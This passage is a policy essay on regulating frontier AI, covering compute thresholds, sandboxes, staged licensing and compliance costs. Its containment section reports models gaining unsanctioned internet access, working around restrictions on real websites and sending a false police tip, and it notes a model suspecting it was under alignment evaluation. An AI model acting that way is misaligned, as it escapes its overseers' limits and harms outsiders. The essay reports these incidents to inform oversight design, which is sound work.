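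It would also need to know the methods, which leading developers do not always publish. Efficiency may not keep improving at its past rate, though there is no sign yet of a slowdown. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. More compute can also reduce loss, so this does not mean that efficiency is now improving seven times faster.

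A developer can also make up for less training by using more compute each time the model answers, which thresholds based on training compute do not count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. Few companies could afford this for millions of customers, but an attacker with a few valuable tasks might.

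### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models give some idea of how quickly others catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. In October it estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is more relevant to catastrophic harm.

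These gaps depend heavily on the tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider historical range of 6 to 18 months and notes that open-weight developers have far smaller budgets than the leading companies.

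A budget that is small by that standard can still be very large. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by less than half in four months, so a developer four months behind the leader must either train on a scale not far below the leader's or learn from the leader's model. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, a company with three employees can use the model without paying for training.

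A firm can also learn from a closed model through distillation, training a new model on the existing one's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators should assume distillation and similar techniques save up to 90% of the training compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a model above the Act's threshold, while California's law did not address distillation.

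### Harm beyond the maker's customers

Aviation regulators can ask less of the maker of a small aeroplane because each aeroplane can hurt only the few people aboard and those beneath it. If the maker sells only ten, the total harm stays small. But a single user of an AI model can run it thousands of times, and can harm people who have no connection to its developer.

Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim needs to click only once. The damage would depend on how many people use Firefox, and hardly at all on the model developer's revenue.

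If thieves copy a closed model, the developer's sales no longer limit the number of copies. A developer with no customers could also lose control of a model it uses only for its own research. Bradford's economic case for exempting small firms depends on harm shrinking towards zero with the size of the firm, but the harm from these risks does not shrink that way.

Still, having fewer users means fewer chances of misuse. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a developer with 500 million users would expect 500 attackers, while one with 10,000 users would have about a 1 per cent chance of having even one. This is a reasonable argument for lighter duties on a small developer, provided the developer keeps its model closed and well protected and can see how customers use it.

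The calculation also assumes that attackers choose a model the way other customers do. If the large developer blocks all 500 attackers and 1 per cent of them look for a less protected model, five may find the small developer, 500 times the original estimate. Exempting the small developer from safeguards would make it more attractive to attackers.

### What else could a law measure?

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring its danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without it. Researchers then measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate. Such tests are a poor way to decide who is exempt, because a developer would have to train and test a model before learning whether the model needed testing. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder,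 also warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them.

Industry proposals have not solved the measurement problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposed federal framework gives far more detail on how Congress would override state laws than on how to measure models or define thresholds.

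OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A developer can measure loss more easily than it can test for dangerous skills, and the limit would still apply to a model that reached the same loss with less compute. But pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan welcomes the idea but considers a loss limit inadequate without other safeguards. To write such a limit into law, a regulator would also need every developer to measure loss on the same text.

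Research spending is harder to reduce with a clever training method, because inventing the method also costs money. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed covering companies with about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic's June 2026 framework kept the $1 billion threshold for research, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and added a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

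SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would restrict how much of their compute the largest developers can use for frontier research. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but predicts that developers will look for ways around its definitions. A company could do its research with models below 10^25 FLOP, which may soon outperform older, larger ones, or let start-ups do some of the research. A spending threshold would also miss a small firm that copied a dangerous capability instead of discovering it.

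Another option is to let a regulator designate individual models, as the European Commission can. This could cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous, but the regulator must first learn that the model exists, which is least likely if the developer is small and has no duty to register. Designation also makes it harder for a firm to plan. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds for including some harmless models and missing some dangerous ones, but they still want clear criteria, because a test that required several judgements would create too much uncertainty.

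A regulator could keep the compute threshold and revise it regularly. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, reviews could be two years apart. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall 36-fold in that time, from 10^26 operations to about 2.8 × 10^24, and even annual reviews would leave time for a sixfold drop. The bill also would not allow the threshold to fall.

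A threshold might not need to fall that fast if society's defences improve. Once software companies have used AI to fix the flaws that last year's models could find, those models are less useful to attackers. Defences against biological weapons are likely to improve more slowly, so a model that could help someone make such a weapon might remain dangerous for years after newer models surpass it.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

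A lower threshold covers more firms. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the bill Anthropic had drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the costs would fall more heavily on smaller developers than on well-funded laboratories. In his view, 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models need, which would be roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

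Anthropic's disclosure four days later undermines that comparison. Some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times 10^25. At the sixfold rate, a developer using 10^25 FLOP could match those models within about 15 months. Other companies may use 10^27 FLOP, but most do not publish their figures.

Sacks's prediction is stronger. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and some of the resulting models will be far behind the frontier. The EU's heavier tier applies regardless of firm size, so it could cover a start-up that trains such a model.

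Anthropic's June framework would avoid this by also testing a developer's revenue or research spending. If the final bill includes the same test, it could not cover most of Silicon Valley, but it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. Lawmakers could limit that problem by applying the revenue or spending test only to expensive duties such as outside audits, while requiring every developer above 10^25 FLOP to report incidents and run basic safety tests.

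Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that some developers might stop training just below a threshold, leaving their models more prone to errors. Such bunching could reduce safety as well as growth.

### Firms that adapt another company's model

Most small AI companies fine-tune an existing large model, training it further on material suited to a particular task, rather than train one from scratch. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a firm takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the firm can use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties. If the firm cannot find out the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

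Few developers who adapt existing models will reach those amounts. In three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos examined, fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the original compute. They found that general performance improved by about 2 per cent, a statistically significant amount, once fine-tuning used 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They recommended that American rules count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original, which is less than half the European threshold.

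That generosity is sensible for an ordinary start-up. A company that teaches a model the vocabulary of insurance claims has not created a new danger, and the original developer has already documented the rest. But a firm could remove a model's safeguards with so little compute that the one-third rule would not make it responsible as a developer. For safety, the amount of compute matters less than whether the firm weakened the safeguards or taught the model something dangerous, such as how to design pathogens.

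If governments licensed frontier models, a firm that adapted an existing model might rely on the original model's approval, as the maker of a generic drug relies on the original drug's trials. A firm that offered an unmodified copy could most easily justify this. The regulator could check that the two models' parameters were identical, which is stronger evidence of sameness than a blood test can give for a generic drug. It would still need to know that the firm's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, were as good as the original developer's.

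A fine-tuned model is a different product from the original. Its developer could repeat the original's safety tests to show that the new version is no more willing or able to help with an attack. Regulators require a generic drug to deliver neither much more nor much less of the active ingredient than the original, but here they would need only an upper limit on danger, since a less dangerous copy would be acceptable. A start-up could cheaply test its model on a standard set of dangerous requests. It would struggle to pay for trials with human novices, so it should have to repeat those only if the cheaper tests or the nature of its changes gave cause for concern.

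The approval would be easier to extend when the original developer keeps the parameters and has customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. The developer can then check what customers change, monitor how they use the result and withdraw access. Nobody has that control over downloaded parameters, so whoever adapts the model would need to supply more of their own evidence.

However a firm obtains the model, the regulator should compare each new version with the approved original, not the most recent adaptation. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, small differences between devices added up over decades. They could add up faster in AI models, because developers can release several adaptations in a week.

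## Can a frontier model be tried out under limited exposure?

A firm that adapts an existing model can rely on the original's approval only if somebody has tested the original. Medicines regulators get their evidence from trials that begin with a few dozen people, and the FCA's sandbox confines a new financial product to a limited group of customers. Several AI laws now provide for sandboxes, but these sandboxes are mostly for products built with AI, such as software that renews prescriptions. None leads to the approval of a frontier model. A developer could still try out such a model in stages while keeping it on its own servers. But the trial would reveal little about rare harms, and incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that a model can affect outsiders during a test with no outside users.

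### Europe's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or a shared one. The maker of an AI system agrees a plan with the national authority and tests the system for a limited time before putting it on the market, sometimes on real users. The authority then writes an exit report, which the bodies that certify the system must take "positively into account". Sandbox testing can therefore shorten a later approval but doesn't replace it.

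The authorities cannot fine a participant under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for any damage to third parties, though a start-up may be unable to pay. The authorities can suspend the test if nobody can reduce a serious risk.

According to the European Commission's page on *Article 58*, sandbox procedures should be simple enough to encourage small firms to take part. These firms also get priority and pay nothing apart from exceptional costs. Articles 59 to 61 permit the reuse of some personal data in a sandbox and set conditions for real-world tests outside one. These tests normally last up to six months, need the informed consent of the people involved, and must allow staff to reverse or ignore the system's decisions.

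Countries had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July gave them another year, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now begin on 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* sets out. If a country opens its sandbox on the last day, a firm will have only four months to join and finish testing before those duties apply.

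Few countries were ready for the old deadline. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain's sandbox was running. Five other countries were building one, four intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain began with 12 high-risk systems, and its authority used the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published that December. The guidelines may help firms that did not take part, but they are not evidence that the participants reached the market sooner or that their products are safer.

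Marcelin also warns that developers may pick the country with the most lenient sandbox. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes to the member states, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

The amendment also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, run an EU-wide sandbox. This sandbox is for AI systems rather than models on their own, and mainly for systems whose maker or corporate group also developed the underlying model. A chatbot from a company that trains its own models could qualify, but a start-up that builds its product on another company's model would usually have to apply to a national sandbox. The EU-level sandbox must give smaller companies priority, though few of them train their own models.

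### Britain's Growth Lab and America's waivers

The British government has so far offered only advice. *AI Growth Lab*, a consultation by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), proposed a sandbox for AI products that existing rules hinder. A more limited lab, for legal services, opened in June 2026. According to the government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, regulators help firms understand the current rules but do not change them, and taking part does not count as approval. This helps a firm that is unsure what the law requires, but not one that knows the law forbids its product.

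UK ministers want new powers to suspend laws during a trial. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) sets out a plan in which the government would identify a law that blocks a new product and legislate for a sandbox. Approved firms could then test the product on the live market, and ministers could seek to make the change permanent if the evidence was good. HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be ready in 2027. The examples include delivery robots, medical treatments and autonomous ships.

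A different British bill comes closer to supervising frontier developers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. A company could not volunteer for this scheme to earn permission to launch.

The SANDBOX Act, which US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask federal agencies to waive regulations that affect their AI products. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, explains that a waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed up to four times, so a company could go ten years without following a rule. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House's science and technology office, which would make the final decision.

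The Center for American Progress, in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill does cover practically any federal agency's regulations, and a ten-year waiver is hard to call a trial. But it would not allow waivers of Acts of Congress, state laws or consumers' existing rights to sue.

The SANDBOX Act would do little for frontier models today, because no federal regulation requires approval for them. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer might ask for a waiver of the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set for safety frameworks. Both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

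A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 provides for an AI sandbox. A company can test an AI system in the sandbox for up to 36 months without some of the state licences it would otherwise need.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has produced more evidence than the other American schemes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs agreements that temporarily adjust how a particular rule applies to one company. The company must obey every other law, and an agreement does not mean that the state endorses its product. Early agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

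The best-documented pilot belongs to Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. A doctor reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it.
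3. The software renews prescriptions largely on its own, and doctors check a random sample.

The company must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. This was a good reason to let the current phase continue, but it did not settle whether the software should ever reach the third phase.

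After about three months, the company had reported no serious safety incidents. Where the software and doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

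Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening, much as Upstart depended on the consumer bureau's restraint.

In October Utah added three more health pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the acne pilot includes initial prescriptions, which Doctronic's agreement had ruled out. All three pilots could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The companies involved include Doctronic, Legion, Nolla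 and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's software, the product does one task, and a doctor can check whether it did the task correctly. A trial of a general-purpose model would not be limited to a single, checkable task. Utah's pilots also relax existing rules that would otherwise block the product, such as the requirement for a doctor's authorisation. No comparable rule keeps a frontier model off the market, so a sandbox has nothing to relax until a legislature creates a licence.

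### Three ways to use a frontier model

If a legislature created one, it would have to decide which uses to allow before full approval. The financial sandboxes suggested four conditions for a reasonable trial, and whether a frontier model can meet them depends on who holds its parameters.

| Condition | On the developer's servers, for chosen partners | Inside the company only | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
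| Few users | Yes, if there is also a limit on how much each partner can run | Few people, but possibly thousands of running copies | No |
| Capped losses | Only if partners restrict what the model can reach | Only if the company does the same | No |
| Visible outcome | Partly, because the developer can keep records of use | To the company, but to a regulator only if it has access | Mostly not |
| A way to stop | Yes, though partners may have come to depend on the model | Yes, provided that the company keeps control of it | No |

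OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, so a company can limit who has access to a frontier model. But the number of partners is a poor measure of exposure, because one partner might connect the model to systems that serve millions of people. A trial licence would therefore need to limit how much each partner uses the model and what the model can do without a person's consent.

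A refund can cover a lost transfer, but no developer could guarantee to undo a large cyberattack. Partners could keep the model away from payment systems and critical equipment until it had a longer track record. They would also need a way to keep operating without the model if the developer ended the trial. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, warns that uncertainty over sudden restrictions can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on these models.

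Internal use doesn't expose customers to the model, but it still carries risk because the company's staff may give the model access to valuable code, research computers and the parameters of other models. *Certified Safe* includes unsanctioned deployment, such as internal use, among the five main challenges for a licensing scheme.

Internal use also weakens one of licensing's main advantages. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they cannot enter the market without approval, whereas large technology companies can budget for fines. A drug earns nothing until its maker can sell it, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write software or speed up its research. It may therefore gain a great deal even if a regulator refuses permission to sell the model. A licence that applied only at launch would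 not cover this internal use.

An open-weight release cannot serve as a trial. The developer could first run the same model on its own servers, which would reveal ordinary faults before publication. The developer would also need to test versions without safeguards, because good behaviour during a hosted trial would be weak evidence of how those versions behave.

### Could access grow in stages?

*Certified Safe* proposes a system modelled on aircraft certification, in which regulation begins before a model is trained. A developer planning a large training run would apply for permission, describing the model, its expected abilities and its security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and issue a document stating how the developer could deploy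 the model and what the developer must monitor afterwards.

Those conditions could include gradually wider access, as in a drug trial. One possible scheme would work like this:

| Stage | Nearest part of drug testing | What it could test | Evidence that could permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained testing | Laboratory and animal tests | Dangerous skills and the strength of safeguards | Results below agreed danger limits, and containment that independent testers could not defeat |
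| Staff use with limited permissions | Phase 1 | Whether the model exceeds its instructions in ordinary work | Complete records of an agreed amount of work, with no serious action left unexplained |
| Chosen partners | Phase 2 | Usefulness, and faults across varied tasks | Fault rates below limits fixed in advance, and proof that monitoring catches problems quickly |
| Wider access with identity checks | Phase 3 | Less common faults and early attempts at misuse | Safeguards that hold up among many users, and prompt action against abuse |

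General access would follow the last stage. Publishing the model's weights would need a separate decision, because successful monitoring on the developer's servers is no evidence that the model would be safe without it.

The scheme could help a small developer if the regulator published the tests and kept to a timetable. The developer could abandon an unsafe model before paying for the larger trials and could charge partners before full approval, and good early results might help it raise money. But the stages would need to depend on the model's abilities and exposure, so that a specialised model that cannot do anything dangerous could move through them quickly, whatever the size of its developer.

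The regulator should also be able to move a model back a stage. Developers often update models and connect them to new tools, and either change could make earlier test results unreliable. Repeating every test after each update would be too slow, but the developer could rerun a standard set of them and limit the model to a smaller group of users if the results changed much.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

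Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple licensing scheme would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons. The regulated product is hard to define. Regulators may not know what harms to expect, let alone how likely they are. Harm can spread beyond the original user, and many companies may share responsibility for a model over its life.

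Three problems make a frontier model harder to test in stages than a drug. A developer may change the model several times before its trial ends, while a drug keeps the same active ingredient from one phase to the next. Researchers choose in advance which effects of a drug to measure, but nobody can list every task a general-purpose model might perform. And a partner's use of a model could harm people who never agreed to take part, whereas a drug trial mostly puts its participants at risk.

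As in a financial sandbox, a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If a trial with *n* independent users produces no serious incidents, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* per user, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After a clean trial with 10,000 users, the rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 150,000 incidents among 500 million users. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a trial would need about 3 million users to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person.

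Even that calculation is too favourable, because a developer would choose partners it trusted, and the people most likely to misuse the model would not be in the trial. Hiring experts to act as attackers is a better way to test whether misuse is possible. But it cannot show how often the public would attempt misuse, or whether somebody outside the company would find an approach that the experts missed.

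A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in a recognisable test weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Patients may also change their behaviour during a drug trial, but trials can compare them with a control group. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in real work would help, provided the model could not easily tell the two apart.

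Carpenter and Ezell still think regulators could overcome some of the problems with approval by learning from other AI rules and improving the tests. *Certified Safe*, from the same year, is more optimistic because developers already build models in a fairly standard sequence and only a small number of models would need approval. But it too identifies reliable experiments and a complete list of safety requirements as major challenges.

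Londoño opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but argues that the FDA at least has an established process and must decide on technical grounds, unlike the White House when it restricted models in 2026. His comparison supports publishing the requirements for each stage, but doesn't settle whether AI needs a licence.

### Can a developer keep the trial contained?

Staged access assumes that a model stays within the limits of its current stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before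 release. These reviews resemble the early steps of a staged trial.

On 9 October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

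One of the models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. A delay that long could defeat the purpose of a staged trial, because the model might reach a much larger group of users before anyone noticed a problem in the previous stage.

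These incidents are too few to show how often containment fails, and neither company reported serious harm. They do show that limiting the number of users is not enough when a model can act outside the trial. OpenAI could pause its work once it knew about the problem, but a regulator could not count on a developer noticing in time.

Cutting off a model's internet access reduces the danger but makes the test less like ordinary use. A model that will later browse websites and operate other companies' software may pass an isolated test and fail when it reaches those systems. Developers could test a model first on realistic copies of websites, then on a few real services whose owners had agreed to take part. Each owner could set limits for their service and report problems directly to the regulator.

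A regulator would need to inspect the containment before the first test begins and again when a more capable model arrives. The developer's staff would still do most of the monitoring, but outside testers could look for gaps and confirm that an order to stop works. A small developer would need much the same safeguards as a large one if its model had the same abilities, so it would be hard to reduce their cost for small firms unless those firms could share a secure testing facility.

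## Would lighter duties protect new AI firms or the established ones?

Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the companies it governs instead of the public, often by keeping out new competitors. It can happen without bad intentions. L. G. Thomas found that large drug companies gained from FDA rules because fewer rivals reached the market. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking regulatory capture. It compares this to letting the makers of original drugs design an approval route so expensive that no generic could use it.

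*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public dispute over this accusation in August 2026. Sacks repeated his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate power but denied that regulation was the cause (Fortune, 2026). Sacks responded that any regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and that models would wait in long queues for approval. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules.

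Some people who want regulation share Sacks's suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Amodei wrote to Congress again around the start of December. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that his proposals had been received coolly outside his company. The proposals are public, so readers can judge them even though nobody can check his motives.

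### What the proposals would do

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not create the queue Sacks describes. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows a developer to publish its report on a new model on the day of release, without waiting for a reply. IAPP's *A view from DC* made the same point about the draft that preceded the bill, which relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over releases.

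The worry applies more strongly to other ideas Amodei supports. In his August post, archived by the newsletter The Code, he was "very supportive" of the administration's reported plan to test frontier models before release, although he wanted to see the details. If developers had to wait for the results, a shortage of testers would create a queue.

Amodei's claim about smaller competitors is mostly right, though it does not fit every newcomer. Lawfare noted that his earlier writing also called for fewer hurdles for young companies away from the frontier, and the laws and bills he has backed exempt nearly all such companies. But Anthropic's June framework would fully cover the pre-revenue lab and the efficient lab from the earlier comparison, which the FRONTIER Act would regulate lightly or not at all. There is a good safety reason to cover both labs, because either could build a dangerous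 model. They are also the kind of newcomer most likely to take business from Anthropic.

Established companies also have a head start on compliance. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A newer company whose revenue passes $500 million may have to develop those practices from scratch. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so Sacks's claim that only Anthropic could easily comply is wrong.

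Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because an exemption from paperwork would not help them if the law required them to monitor users or withdraw a model, which open weights make impossible. After Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring legislators into restricting open-source models, according to Fortune. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Such rules would matter more to these developers than any exemption for small firms.

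Kahn's restaurant example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. He concedes that large chains probably comply more easily. His better argument is that the public benefits from food-safety rules anyway. That is a reason to have the rules, but it doesn't show that they leave competition unharmed.

### Compliance costs and training costs

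Published estimates of what frontier AI laws cost are scarce and rough. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how much staff time a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, was criticising the bill. He used a June 2025 version, which was later amended. The amendments lowered the penalties, among other changes, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", and guesses by language models deserve at least as much caution.

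At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate is about $560,000. For comparison, *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars.

The table applies three levels of compliance cost to three developers. The smallest spends $80 million in a year, all of it on one training run at the threshold. The next spends $333 million a year, just enough over three years to meet the spending test for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. The largest, the established lab from the earlier comparison, spends about $8.3 billion a year. The second row adds ten outside evaluators working for three months at the same hourly rate. The $10 million in the third row is an assumption.

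| Yearly cost of compliance | $80 million developer | $333 million developer | $8.3 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $560,000 for staff time | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| $1.6 million, with an outside audit | 2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| $10 million, with extensive safety trials | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |

Paperwork would take up about a hundred times as large a share of training costs for the smallest developer as for the largest, the same ratio as in the example of the two firms seeking a licence. But paperwork alone would hardly stop anyone who could afford the training run. A real developer also pays for researchers and failed experiments, so paperwork would be an even smaller share of its total spending. Extensive trials could be a serious burden for the smallest developer, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to run them.

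If the threshold fell to 10^25 operations, a training run of that size would cost about $8 million, other things being equal. Staff time would add 7 per cent to that, and the trials would cost more than the training. A law with that threshold needs a second test of revenue or spending, like the one in Anthropic's framework, before it imposes expensive duties.

The cost of reaching the frontier has risen quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-3 cost $2.1 million to train and GPT-4 cost $41 million. In 2024 Amodei predicted that training runs would cost about $1 billion, then $10 billion in the next generation. Even if those forecasts were too high, the cost of computing and research keeps far more firms away from the frontier than reporting duties do.

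### Start-ups that build on other companies' models

Most AI start-ups never train a frontier model, so the frontier laws require almost nothing of them. Laws on how businesses use AI are a bigger threat to them. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) examined AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that make consequential decisions about people. Its definitions were so broad that a state agency warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Rinehart again used language models to estimate the cost, which came to $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. For the 20-person start-up in the earlier comparison, with sales of about $2 million a year, that would be 10 to 30 per cent of sales. The estimate is weak, but even a quarter of that cost would burden such a firm more than the whole FRONTIER Act.

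Frontier rules can still affect these start-ups through their suppliers. A start-up built on Fable lost its main component when the government restricted the model in June. If strict rules made developers stop publishing open-weight models, start-ups would have fewer alternatives and less bargaining power over price. But a start-up could benefit from an audit its supplier paid for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that customers and insurers could rely on a shared audit of the underlying model instead of each investigating it.

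### Costs that remain after an exemption

Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to help developers get insurance and win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. A small developer exempt from an audit by law might therefore still need one to sell to a hospital. Of their four proposed levels of assurance, they recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level up for the companies closest to the state of the art. Small developers would avoid much of the expense if buyers accepted the lowest level for less capable models, but the legal exemption would help them little if every buyer demanded the same assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic provides.

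A growing developer also faces a sudden increase in duties when it reaches the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. The table suggests that these duties would cost a firm at the threshold 0.5 to 3 per cent of its spending, which is probably too little to make investors want it to stop growing. Finding an auditor before the bill's 90-day deadline could be harder than meeting that cost.

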